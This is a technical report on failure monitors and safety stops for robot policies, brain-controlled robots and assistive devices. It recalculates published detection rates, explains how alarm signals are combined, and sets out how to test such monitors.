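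The standard covers only industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's exclusions, including medical robots, service robots that interact with the public and consumer products for the home. The kitchen arm in this report's examples would therefore fall outside the standard, although the arm's designer could still follow the same principles.

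Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from a person to stop before contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that the new edition partly incorporates, gives a formula for the minimum distance:

distance = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + margins for measurement error

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the system's reaction time, T_s the time the robot needs to brake and B its braking distance. Suppose the person approaches at 2 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot brakes in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The minimum distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.05 metres, plus the margins. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes with the same deceleration, the minimum distance falls to about 0.59 metres plus the margins, so slowing down lets the robot keep working when someone comes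 closer.

The formula also shows why a learned monitor is a poor basis for this function. If the monitor has to wait up to 0.4 seconds for the next policy query, the reaction time rises to 0.5 seconds and the minimum distance at full speed rises to 2.25 metres.

Reliability is a greater obstacle. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists the reliability levels that the new edition accepts for safety functions, one of which is fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 7 million hours without a dangerous failure. A monitor that misses a quarter of failures can add protection but can't replace a certified stop.

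Fixed assumptions about how people move make robots stop more than necessary. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, criticise the usual assumption that a person moves at constant speed. They use measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot while the robot brakes, and adjust the robot's speed accordingly. They tested this in simulation and on an industrial arm. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) instead calibrates its predictions of the region where a person could be. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than with the constant-speed model in the ISO 13855 standard, which leaves the robot more room to work.

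### Plain halts or graded responses

The main argument for a plain halt is that a designer can test it thoroughly. A robot that either runs or stops has two transitions, while one with four response levels has twelve, and each transition can happen mid-grasp or with a full mug in the gripper. A halt also needs only one threshold and no estimate of failure probability, and the designer can measure the robot's stopping distance directly.

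Graded responses allow the robot to act on weaker evidence and lose fewer tasks. Suppose that the failure probability is 1% in 80% of rollouts, 10% in another 15%, and 50% in the remaining 5%. With the costs from the earlier derivation, the average expected cost per rollout is

- 4.8 units if the robot always continues,
- 2.9 units if it can only continue or stop,
- 2.2 units if it can also slow down.

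Stopping alone achieves about 70% of the possible reduction in average loss. Slowing provides the rest, because a 10% risk justifies slowing but not stopping. If slowing averted only 20% of the harm instead of 60%, the average loss would be 2.8 units, and the extra level would hardly be worth the testing it requires.

A certified safety system can stop the robot when measured force, speed or distance crosses a limit, while the learned monitor handles slowing, replanning and asking for help. The monitor should be able to make the robot more cautious but never to cancel a stop from the safety system. If the robot cannot safely lose power, the safety system has to trigger a tested recovery movement before cutting it.

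Before adding a response level, the designer should measure how much harm it prevents. In simulation, this means repeating the same failed rollouts with and without the response, as Cao and colleagues did for stopping. Among 25 rollouts that would otherwise fail, slowing should save about 15 if it prevents 60% of failures and about 5 if it prevents 20%, so even a small test can distinguish a useful level from a nearly useless one.

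## Testing which failure types the combined monitor catches

A monitor's overall detection rate depends on the mix of failures in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of fumbles and 10% of wrong-goal errors, and the test contains no other failures. The monitor catches 86.5% of all failures if nine in ten are fumbles, but only 52.5% if half are. A designer who moves the monitor to a new robot or task therefore needs to know the detection rate for each type of failure and which signals that rate depends on.

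### The test procedure

The test uses recorded rollouts, both successful and failed, with every signal computed on all of them.

1. Watch the failed rollouts and sort them by type without looking at the signals. If "erratic" simply meant that the plan-consistency signal was high, that signal would catch every erratic failure by definition.
2. Count the detected failures of each type, and report the counts as well as the percentages. False alarms occur in successful rollouts, so they have one rate for the whole monitor.
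3. List which signals raised an alarm in each rollout.
4. Remove one signal at a time and count again.
5. Repeat the test under changed conditions, such as new objects, new lighting or a different policy.

The ten mug rollouts illustrate step 4. With image novelty, entropy and the wrong-goal signal joined by OR, removing one signal has these effects:

| Signal removed | Failures no longer caught | False alarms avoided |
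|---|---|---|
| Image novelty | 9 (arm hovers) | 3 (cereal box) |
| Entropy | none | 5 (brief hesitation) |
| Wrong goal | 10 (wrong coaster) | none |

Under the nested rule from earlier, "wrong goal, or novelty and entropy together", entropy prevents the false alarm for the cereal box, even though it appears to add nothing here. The designer should therefore run the removal test on the rule that the robot will use.

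If the remaining thresholds stay fixed, the removal test shows what happens when a signal fails in service. To test whether the removed signal was worth including, the designer instead recalibrates the remaining signals to the original overall false-alarm rate.

Comparing monitors by AUROC alone can also understate how much a signal contributes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a monitor that reads the vision-language backbone and the action-generating network of the policy π₀.₅. With both parts, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991 and caught 99% of failures in simulation. Without the backbone, the AUROC fell only to 0.985, but the monitor caught just 84% of failures.

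A simple timer is a useful baseline. Failed rollouts often run until the time limit, so an alarm that goes off once a rollout has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones will catch many failures using only elapsed time. In the same study, such a timer had a median delay of 49 to 158 steps after failure onset, compared with 10 to 28 steps for the monitors. A monitor that is no faster than the timer is probably detecting little more than the rollout's length.

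Some rollouts don't fit clearly into either group. For example, a robot can close a box but damage a lid. Agia and colleagues kept successes with unacceptable behaviour out of their calibration set, but labelled test rollouts only by whether the robot completed the task, so an alarm for a damaged lid would count as false. It's better to report such rollouts separately.

### Sentinel: one detector for each kind of failure

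Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses separate detectors for two types of failure. One, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. The other, a vision-language model, checks video for stalled or misdirected progress. STAC runs at every policy query, whereas the vision-language model ran only twice per rollout in the experiments. The robot stops if either detector raises an alarm.

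Agia and colleagues tested each kind of failure with changes that mainly provoke it. When they rescaled the box in the box-closing task, the two robots tended to collide with the box or its lids. In another simulated task, two robots cover an object with a cloth. When the object was in an unfamiliar position, the robots typically moved smoothly and consistently but let go of the cloth before reaching the object. A third test used a real robot that pushes a chair under a table.

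| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (mostly erratic) | STAC | 99% | 6% | 0.96 |
| | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 0.87 |
| | Sentinel | 100% | 13% | 0.91 |
| Covering an object (mostly consistent) | STAC | 12% | 7% | 0.58 |
| | Vision-language model | 85% | 7% | 0.90 |
| | Sentinel | 88% | 11% | 0.88 |
| Pushing a real chair | STAC | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
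| | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 0.95 |
| | Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 0.95 |

In both simulated tests, one detector alone was more accurate than Sentinel. But it was a different detector each time, and an operator doesn't know in advance how the robot will fail. Sentinel caught at least 88% of the failures in every test, while the vision-language model caught as few as 77% and STAC as few as 12%. The vision-language model was also slow. In the box-closing task, it raised its alarms after about 21 of the 24 seconds the robots had to finish.

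The percentages for the cloth task are consistent with a test of 34 failures and 44 successes. If those were the numbers, the vision-language model and STAC together caught one more failure than the vision-language model alone, and raised two more false alarms. STAC was therefore almost no help in this task, although it was the better detector of the two in the box task.

The earlier figure of 44% for STAC on consistent failures combines the cloth task with a second set of box-closing rollouts. Since STAC caught only 12% of the failures in the cloth task, it must have caught far more than 44% in the other set. One possible reason is that Agia and colleagues sorted failures by test condition rather than individually, so some of the box-closing failures may have been partly erratic. Sentinel's reported overall detection rate of more than 97% is also a pooled figure, and its rate in the cloth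 task was lower, at 88%.

The argument for OR is that the second category contains every failure outside the first, so one good detector for each category covers all failures. OR also needs no failed rollouts, which fitting weights would require. Sentinel uses only successful rollouts and a task description. With OR, it is also easy to see which detector raised an alarm, which helps in choosing a response. Agia acknowledges in the 2026 dissertation that the two categories may not cover all failures and that OR may add false alarms.

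The false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of vision-language model. GPT-4o worked well on the box task but flagged 95% of successes on the cloth task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked well on the cloth task but flagged 65% of successes on the box task. Because Sentinel raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does, either error rate would have made it useless. Newer models would probably do better, but a designer who replaces the model should still repeat the test on every task.

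GPT-4o caught all the failures when the boxes resembled those in training, but 69% when the boxes were rescaled. STAC caught at least 99% in both cases. GPT-4o's 100% is less certain because the policy failed in only 9% of the rollouts with familiar boxes.

STAC caught fewer failures when the robot queried its policy more often. In the task with the T-shaped object, it caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions per query, 78% with four and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues suggest that too little changes in two steps for the plans to differ. If the robot responds to an alarm by executing shorter chunks, that response would make STAC less sensitive. The test should therefore include rollouts in which the robot has already slowed down or shortened its chunks.

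### What each branch of ReAP catches

Liu and colleagues published the counts needed for step 3 of the procedure. ReAP's detector judges the current image, and its predictor judges the expected result of the proposed actions. The table shows which of them raised an alarm in 150 simulated rollouts for each of two policies:

| Alarm from | OpenVLA, failed | OpenVLA, successful | π₀, failed | π₀, successful |
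|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

With OpenVLA, the predictor alone catches 41 + 17 = 58 failures and raises 13 false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is (0.77 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.80. OR catches 62 failures and raises 21 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Adding the detector therefore catches four more failures but raises eight more false alarms. If the robot fails in 5% of rollouts, adding the detector is worthwhile only when a missed failure is at least 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

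With π₀, the detector is the more valuable branch. Adding it to the predictor catches nine more failures and raises only one more false alarm, which is worthwhile once a missed failure is 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With the other policy, one branch of the same monitor design is nearly redundant.

These counts come from one training run and one false-alarm target. Averaged over three runs and five targets, OR has slightly higher balanced accuracy than the predictor on OpenVLA, 0.770 to 0.764. OR also raises its alarms earlier, 33% of the way into the rollout instead of 41%, which the counts don't reflect. The comparison is not quite fair to the predictor, because OR is allowed more false alarms. With a lower threshold, the predictor alone might catch some of the four failures too.

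The counts also show whether the two branches miss the same failures. If their misses were independent,

expected shared misses = (misses of A × misses of B) / number of failures.

With OpenVLA, the predictor misses 17 of the 75 failures and the detector misses 30. If these misses were independent, we would expect 17 × 30 / 75 = 6.8 shared misses, but there are 13. With π₀, the predictor misses 18 of the 60 failures and the detector misses 13, so we would expect 18 × 13 / 60 = 3.9 shared misses, but there are 9. For either policy, independent misses would overlap this much in only about one test in a thousand.

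Combining the branches with OR caught 83% of OpenVLA's failures and 85% of π₀'s. Based on the branches' separate detection rates, the expected figures were 91% and 94% if the branches detected failures independently.

Liu and colleagues give examples of failures that only one branch caught. Only the predictor raised an alarm when a gripper rotated too far during a grasp. Failures that were already visible, such as a tipped object or a failed insertion, were caught only by the detector. But Liu and colleagues do not count alarms by type of failure, so it is unclear what the 13 failures that both branches missed have in common.

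### Why signals miss the same failures

ReAP's two branches, the detector and the predictor, use the same camera images and the same network to compress them. The predictor also reuses the detector's final layer, and both branches learned from the same failed rollouts. If the compressed image leaves out a detail, such as which coaster is the left one, neither branch can use it.

Signals that share no parts can still miss the same failures, because some types of failure are harder to detect. Suppose two signals each catch 90% of fumbles and 10% of wrong-goal errors, and their misses are independent within each type. Both then miss 1% of the fumbles and 81% of the wrong-goal errors, which is 41% of all failures if the two types are equally common. Each signal misses half of all failures, so assuming independence across all failures would predict only 25%. Adding two more signals of the same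 kind would help little compared with adding one that detects wrong-goal errors well. The designer should therefore count shared misses separately for each type.

Several answers from the same model are not fully independent evidence. In the cloth task, Agia and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three different prompts and took a majority vote. Individually, the prompts caught 79%, 94% and 76% of failures. The vote caught 85%, but it would have caught 93% if the errors had been independent. The gap is about three failures, so it could be chance, but it is what one would expect when the same model assesses the same video three times.

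A signal's errors also persist over time. When a policy carries a mug smoothly to the wrong coaster, entropy is low at every query for the same reason, so fifty low readings are little better evidence than one. If the signal instead had an independent 10% chance of catching the failure at each query, it would catch it within 50 queries 99.5% of the time.

A different kind of sensor removes some of these common causes. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT*, added cameras and gas sensors to a mobile robot that carries samples around a chemistry laboratory. A camera can detect a dropped vial or a glove on the floor, and a gas sensor can detect vapour from a leak that the camera can't see. While driving, the robot works as follows:

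1. One image classifier checks the floor up to 0.7 metres ahead for hazards, while the gas sensor monitors the air within about a metre.
2. The robot stops if either detects a hazard.
3. A vision-language model then classifies the hazard from the image.
4. If the model considers the scene safe, the robot drives on. Otherwise, it sends the image and the readings to a chemist and waits for permission.

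Any one sensor can trigger the first alarm, but a second check based on the camera determines whether the robot stays stopped. If invisible vapour spreads over a clean floor, the gas sensor stops the robot, but the vision-language model detects no hazard and the robot may drive on. A test of the combined monitor with a leak over a clean floor would reveal this problem, which separate sensor tests would miss. The two image models also share a camera, so one dirty lens could mislead both. The system's check for blurred images should catch some of these cases.

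In Veeramani and colleagues' simulated hazard scenarios, the combined system missed no hazards and raised no false alarms. It was also more accurate than the average of its individual sensing modes on both driving and handling samples. Beating the average is a weak test, because the combination may still be less accurate than its best mode. If one mode is right 70% of the time and another 90%, a combination that is right 85% of the time beats the 80% average but is worse than the second mode alone. A stronger test would compare the combination with the best single mode, and then with each pair.

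### How many failures a test needs

Small tests can't give precise detection rates for each failure type. In the chair-pushing test, Sentinel caught all ten failures, but a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 10% of one type of failure, the designer needs to test it on 29 failures of that type with no misses. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 failures of that type.

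Rare failure types take many rollouts to test. If a policy fails in 20% of rollouts, and 12% of those failures involve the wrong destination, collecting 60 such failures takes about 2,500 rollouts. Provoking these failures deliberately is usually better. For a wrong-goal error, the designer can give the policy the coaster on the right as its goal while giving the monitor the one on the left. The policy then moves smoothly and confidently to the wrong place. This doesn't reproduce every natural wrong-goal error, because the policy is correctly following the instruction it was given, but it needs few rollouts and is a first test that a wrong-goal signal should pass.

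The real-robot results in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026) are uncertain because the samples were small. In one task, a robot arm placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. In the other, it stacked cups. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts at the stove task and 14 of 22 at the cup task, leaving only eight successes in each. The 95% intervals for the main monitor's AUROC ran from 0.44 to 0.95 for the stove task and from 0.33 to 0.86 for the cup task. Both intervals include 0.5, the value for random guessing.

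Averaging three scores worked best for the stove, catching 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes (13%), though the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. Taking the highest of the three scores, which had worked best on two sets of simulated tasks, gave an AUROC of only 0.68 for the stove and 0.43 for the cups. The maximum's advantage over the average in simulation didn't carry over to the robot, although with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

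The best monitor detected 8 of the 14 failures, but this overall rate does not show how much its results differed by failure type. Among the cup failures, it caught all six that involved the second cup and missed all four that involved the first. If the type made no difference, a split like this would occur only once in 210 times. The study attributes the misses to the fact that attempts that fail on the first cup stop before they reach any state the monitor has learned to recognise.

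In the robot tests, the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the images in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% in the simulated OpenVLA rollouts. According to the study, the small number of attempts was not the main reason for the monitor's weak performance on the robot. When the researchers cut the simulated data to the same number of attempts, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. More attempts would narrow the intervals but would not improve the monitor. The operator should let failed test rollouts run longer where it is safe.

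Repeated attempts are also less informative when they are alike. All 14 cup failures came from one arrangement of the cups, and all 11 stove failures involved the lid. Cup failures from 14 different arrangements would be a better test.

Comparing two signals on the same rollouts takes less data, because the comparison depends only on the failures that exactly one of them catches. In the ReAP counts for OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 17 failures and the detector alone caught 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. For π₀, the predictor alone caught 4 and the detector alone caught 9. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time, so the detector's lead is not reliable.

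### When a signal is lost, stuck or manipulated

Sensors and network connections fail during operation, and the effect depends on the fusion rule. In the earlier calculation with two independent signals, each rule has a 5% false-alarm rate when both signals work, and the failure being detected raises both scores by one standard deviation. The table gives each rule's detection rate, followed by its false-alarm rate, when the second signal is faulty.

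| Second signal | Sum | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 41% / 5% | 31% / 5% | 35% / 5% |
| Lost, and replaced by its normal average | 9% / 1% | 17% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Stuck three standard deviations too high | 95% / 75% | 100% / 100% | 59% / 22% |
| Stuck three standard deviations too low | 0% / 0% | 17% / 3% | 0% / 0% |

An OR combination still works when one signal goes silent, but a signal stuck too high makes it stop the robot every time. With AND, one silent signal disables the whole monitor. Both faults degrade a sum. Clipping negative scores to zero helps when a signal is stuck too low, because that signal then does no more harm than a lost one.

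An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses, for example by covering a camera or placing a confusing pattern in its view. Under a k-of-n rule, the attacker must silence n − k + 1 signals to be sure of preventing an alarm, or trigger k signals to force one. With three signals, this means silencing all three or triggering one under OR, silencing one or triggering all three under AND, and silencing or triggering two under two-of-three voting. These numbers assume that the attacker must manipulate each signal separately. If all three signals depend on one camera, covering the lens may be enough under any rule.

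A silent failure is especially dangerous because the robot appears to be working normally. If Sentinel lost its connection to the vision-language model and treated the missing answers as "no alarm", it would be left with only STAC, which caught 12% of failures in the cloth task. The monitor should therefore treat a missing or outdated reading as a fault. It can then switch to thresholds calibrated for the remaining signals and make the robot more cautious until the missing signal returns.

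To test how sensor faults affect the monitor, the designer should disconnect, freeze and delay whole sensors during failed and successful rollouts, then count the detections by failure type again. Setting one score to zero at a time isn't enough, because an unplugged camera can disable the novelty signal, the image detector and the vision-language model at once, and it also changes what the policy does.

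## Worked example: two monitors that act on predicted intent and confidence

Some robots act on an estimate of what a person wants, so their monitors have to assess how reliable that estimate is. GUARDIAN, a monitor from 2025, checks commands decoded from brain signals before a robot carries them out. A second monitor, from 2026, determines whether an assistive device should help with a person's predicted next movement. For both, a failure is an action the person did not intend. The published figures for both are detailed enough for a reviewer to recalculate.

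### GUARDIAN: six checks before a movement

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. GUARDIAN's test data come from nine healthy volunteers who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. GUARDIAN translates these into four robot actions: grasp, release, move and rotate. Each decision takes five steps:

1. A trained classifier, the decoder, gives each action i a probability pᵢ.
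2. The monitor pulls the probabilities toward 25% by computing qᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)/4, where α is a mixing weight.
3. It checks the signal in three ways. The normalised entropy −½ Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ must be at most 0.75, on a scale where 1 means that all four actions are equally likely. A score for artefacts, such as muscle activity, must stay below its own threshold, and so must a score for how often the decoded intent has flipped over recent readings.
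4. A planner turns the most likely action into a plan, which must meet three logical conditions. Under the planning rules, for example, the robot can grasp an item only if its gripper is empty and at the item's location.
5. If any of the six checks fails, the robot halts. Otherwise it executes the next step of the plan.

This is an OR rule. Suppose α is 0.8, and the decoder gives "grasp" a probability of 70% and each of the other actions 10%. Mixing changes these to 61% and 13%. The normalised entropy is then 0.79, so the robot halts. If "grasp" has 80% and the other actions again share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.69 and the reading passes. The cut-off is a decoder probability of about 74% for "grasp".

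Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If "grasp" has 70% and "release" has the other 30%, the entropy is 0.69 and the reading passes, although the first reading, which also gave "grasp" 70%, did not. The entropy is lower because the decoder has ruled out the other two actions, but it may still confuse an action with its opposite. For a robot holding a cup, a limit on the probability of "release" would be a more direct check.

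The logical conditions can reject an impossible action but not an unwanted one. If the robot is holding the cup and the decoder confidently reads "release" when the person is thinking of "rotate", the plan meets the logical conditions, and only the signal checks can prevent the robot from dropping the cup.

### The results, and a monitor that always halts

Kim, who designed GUARDIAN with Parker Jones, gives results for four decoders in *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces*, a presentation on GUARDIAN and related systems. Kim defines the safety rate as the share of trials in which the monitor halts a wrong command or lets a correct one through. This is the monitor's accuracy, so halting a correct command lowers it as much as allowing an unintended movement does.

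A monitor that always halts is correct whenever the decoder is wrong, so its safety rate is 100% minus the decoder's accuracy. The last column of the table shows this rate.

| Decoder | Decoder accuracy | Trials halted | Safety rate | Safety rate if the robot always halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 52.3% | 94.2% | 54% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 68.1% | 95.8% | 70% |
| Lightweight CNN | 28% | 70.4% | 96.3% | 72% |
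| Real Intent | 27% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 73% |

The Real Intent decoder is barely more accurate than guessing among four actions, yet it has the highest safety rate. This is partly because most of its commands are wrong, so halting is usually correct. GUARDIAN's reported rates are still 24 to 40 percentage points above those of constant halting, so frequent decoder errors alone do not explain them.

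A better decoder changes the baseline. *ATCNet-CIAM for Multi-Session Motor Imagery EEG Signal Classification* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 86.3% on the same recordings. With that decoder, always halting would score about 14% and never halting about 86%, so a safety rate of 94% would be a much smaller improvement over the better of the two trivial monitors.

A reviewer can recover the underlying counts from three published figures. If a is the decoder's accuracy, h the share of trials halted and S the safety rate, then

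share of trials in which the monitor halts a wrong command = (S + h − a) / 2.

For Real Intent, this gives (0.970 + 0.712 − 0.270) / 2 = 0.706. In 1,000 trials, the decoder issues 730 wrong commands. The monitor halts 706 of them and lets 24 through. It also halts 6 of the 270 correct commands, leaving 264 intended movements. So 24 of the robot's 288 movements, or about 8%, are unintended. Across the four decoders, the unintended share is 8 to 10%. Taking the 97% safety rate as the share of movements that are safe would considerably underestimate the risk.

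The robot also gets little done. With Real Intent, it makes an intended movement in 26% of trials, so each intended movement takes almost four attempts on average. In an earlier brain-controlled system that Kim describes, a task took 20 minutes on average, and about 80% of that time was spent on the person deciding and the computer decoding.

### Is the safety rate plausible?

These figures are possible only if GUARDIAN separates right commands from wrong ones almost perfectly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the upper limit on accuracy for any system that acts only on some predictions. If a decoder is right in a share *a* of cases and the system acts in a larger share *c*, at most *a*/*c* of its actions can be right. For Real Intent, the limit is 0.270 / 0.288, or 94%, and the figures imply that 92% of actions were right.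 The other three decoders are also within about four percentage points of their limits.

GUARDIAN's figures imply that 90% of the commands it executes with its Riemannian decoder are right, although that decoder is right only 30% of the time. Another EEG study suggests that this would be exceptional. *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested several decoders on the same recordings, with accuracies between 57% and 72%. Rejecting the 70% of trials with the highest uncertainty raised one decoder's accuracy on the rest from just under 60% to over 80%. GUARDIAN halts about as often with its Riemannian decoder, but it has additional checks, so the comparison does not rule out the 90% figure.

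GUARDIAN's calibration figures are harder to reconcile with its results. When the Riemannian decoder was about 94% confident, it was right in 35% of cases, and when it was about 56% confident, it was right in 32%. Its confidence therefore barely predicts whether a command is right. If its confidence were well calibrated, nearly every value would be close to 30%, the entropy check would almost always fail, and the monitor would score about 70%, the same as one that always halts.

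The printed settings for this decoder, a mixing weight of 0.5 and an entropy threshold of 0.75, contradict the reported halt rate. Even if the decoder is completely certain, mixing lowers the top probability from 100% to 62.5% and raises the other three to 12.5% each. The normalised entropy is then 0.774, which is above the threshold. The robot would therefore have to halt in every trial, but the reported share is 68.1%.

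A robot built to the printed procedure would never move, so the experiment must have differed from it. The entropy check may have used the decoder's original probabilities instead of the mixed ones. A decoder would then need only about 65% confidence to pass, assuming the remaining probability is spread evenly.

### What the confidence threshold achieves alone

GUARDIAN's designers also tested a threshold on confidence alone, at ten settings. For each decoder, the table shows the setting whose halt rate is closest to the full monitor's.

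| Decoder | Confidence threshold | Halted, confidence alone | Safety rate, confidence alone | Halted, full monitor | Safety rate, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.7 | 54.2% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 94.2% |
| Riemannian | 0.8 | 69.4% | 61.3% | 68.1% | 95.8% |
| Lightweight CNN | 0.7 | 63.8% | 62.3% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Real Intent | 0.8 | 77.8% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 97.0% |

At similar halt rates, the full monitor's safety rate is 28 to 42 percentage points higher. Real Intent has the highest value at any confidence setting, 70.3%, but always halting would achieve 73%. The remaining checks would have to account for nearly all of GUARDIAN's advantage.

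The causes of the halts make that unlikely. According to the designers, uncertainty caused 38.2% of halts with EEGNet. Across the decoders, artefacts caused 9 to 11%, flips of intent 3 to 6%, and logical violations the fewest. For EEGNet, these shares add up to at most 62%, so they cannot account for all the halts. They would fit the 52.3% total if they were shares of trials instead.

On that reading, checks other than uncertainty halted 14.1% of EEGNet's trials. A confidence threshold of 0.6 halts 38.9% of trials, almost the same share as the uncertainty check, and gives a safety rate of 48.9%. Each further halt on a wrong command corrects one decision, so the other checks could add at most 14.1 percentage points, for a safety rate of 63%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 80% for the Riemannian decoder, but its reported rate is 95.8%.

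The confidence test is also internally inconsistent. With no halts, the safety rate should equal the decoder's accuracy, and with constant halts it should equal the error rate, so the two should add up to 100%. For the Riemannian decoder, they are 32.0% and 62.4%, a total of 94.4%. Different sets of trials could explain this gap and perhaps part of the larger one. An entropy threshold also selects slightly different readings than a confidence threshold does.

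The 94 to 97% cannot serve as evidence until someone reproduces it from the public code with a stated set of trials and thresholds. This arithmetic does not identify which figure is wrong or show that a monitor of this design would work badly. At least one error understates GUARDIAN's result. In a test of statistical significance, the designers' formula gives a t statistic of 9.9, not the printed 3.28.

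### A graduated response made of halts

GUARDIAN's designers describe its response to worsening signals as graduated. With EEGNet as the decoder, accuracy fell from 48.2% in the first ten minutes of a session to 42.9% in the last ten. Over the same period, the share of halted trials rose from 49.2% to 57.9% and the safety rate from 93.8% to 95.2%.

The robot halts more often as the signal gets worse, but halting is its only response. A robot with the response bands described earlier could also slow down or ask the person to confirm. The higher safety rate is weak evidence of successful adaptation, because a monitor that always halts would have improved from 51.8% to 57.1% over the same period, only because the decoder made more mistakes. For the same reason, it is unclear how much of the 1.7-fold increase in correct halts under simulated noise comes from better decisions about when to halt.

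GUARDIAN makes each decision in less than a millisecond and can make 100 per second. But EEGNet's input consists of 1,001 samples at 250 per second, or four seconds of brain activity. If the person changes their mind, most of that input still reflects the earlier intention for a while, however fast the monitor runs.

### An ACT/HOLD gate for assistive devices

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, describe a simpler monitor for a device that supports people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device should help with intended movements, such as reaching for a cup, without amplifying involuntary ones. It works as follows:

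1. A small neural network receives two seconds of data on the person's gaze and hands and the colours in the scene.
2. It predicts the next action from 21 classes, consisting of 20 common verbs such as "pour" and "cut" and one class for everything else.
3. A calibration step, such as temperature scaling, corrects the confidence in the most likely action.
4. The gate switches to ACT, and the device assists, when this confidence reaches an upper threshold. It returns to HOLD when the confidence drops below a lower one.

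The gap between the thresholds is the hysteresis described earlier. After each switch, the gate also ignores further changes for a short refractory period. In HOLD, the device follows the person's movement without helping, so a missed assist normally does less harm than a wrong one. That makes HOLD a gentler fallback than stopping an arm mid-task.

The network combines the gaze, hand and scene data into one confidence score, and the gate checks only that score. This makes the gate vulnerable to a lost input. When Gaus and colleagues removed either the hand or the scene data, accuracy fell almost to chance. The gate would protect the person only if confidence also fell sharply, so a separate check for missing data would be safer.

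If the refractory period applies in both directions, as described, it breaks the earlier rule that a hold time should not delay a more cautious response. At 25 readings per second, a 200-millisecond period would prevent the device from withdrawing a wrong assist until five readings had passed.

### What happened at a threshold of 0.5

Gaus and colleagues tested the gate on recordings of 32 people working in a kitchen, with different people for training, calibration and testing. The action the network rated most likely was right 40% of the time. Temperature scaling cut the network's average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.07. In a replay of the recordings with a threshold of 0.5, the share of assists that were right rose from 0.62 without calibration to 0.80 with it, which Gaus and colleagues call a 47% relative improvement. Coverage, the share of time in which the device assists, fell by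 more than half.

The relative improvement in precision is 0.80 / 0.62 − 1, or 29%. The 47% figure matches the relative fall in the share of wrong assists, from 0.38 to 0.20. Both are worth reporting.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the monitor acting less often. Calibration lowered the overconfident scores, so fewer predictions reached the 0.5 threshold. Raising the threshold on the uncalibrated scores might have had a similar effect. Gaus and colleagues state that calibration improved precision at any fixed coverage. The size of that gain matters more than the comparison at a fixed threshold, but it is probably small, since Rabanser and Papernot found that such corrections rarely change how predictions rank.

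In the typical settings that Gaus and colleagues describe, the calibrated gate had a precision of about 0.65 at a coverage of 0.5, and about 0.80 at a coverage of 0.25. If the setting with a coverage of 0.25 corresponds to the threshold of 0.5, the uncalibrated gate must have acted more than half the time to reach its precision of 0.62. By this rough estimate, calibration might improve precision by only a few percentage points at equal coverage. Its main benefit would be that a threshold means roughly the same thing for different groups of people.

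The next table shows the counts for these settings per 1,000 predictions. It also shows GUARDIAN's safety rate for each one, which here counts wrong predictions that the gate held back as well as correct assists.

| Setting | Right assists | Wrong assists | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 402 | 598 | 40% |
| Coverage 0.5 | 325 | 175 | 75% |
| Coverage 0.25 | 200 | 50 | 75% |
| Always hold | 0 | 0 | 60% |

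Lowering coverage from 0.5 to 0.25 removes 125 wrong assists and 125 right ones. The safety rate is the same at both settings, but the person would experience them very differently. The stricter setting is better if a wrong assist does more harm than a right one does good. Gaus and colleagues assume this is true for people whom an unexpected force could throw off balance.

### How far the threshold limits errors

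Gaus and colleagues also derive a lower limit on precision. If confidence above a threshold τ differs from actual accuracy by at most ε, at least a fraction τ − ε of the assists should be right. With a threshold of 0.8 and an error of 0.05, the limit would be 75%.

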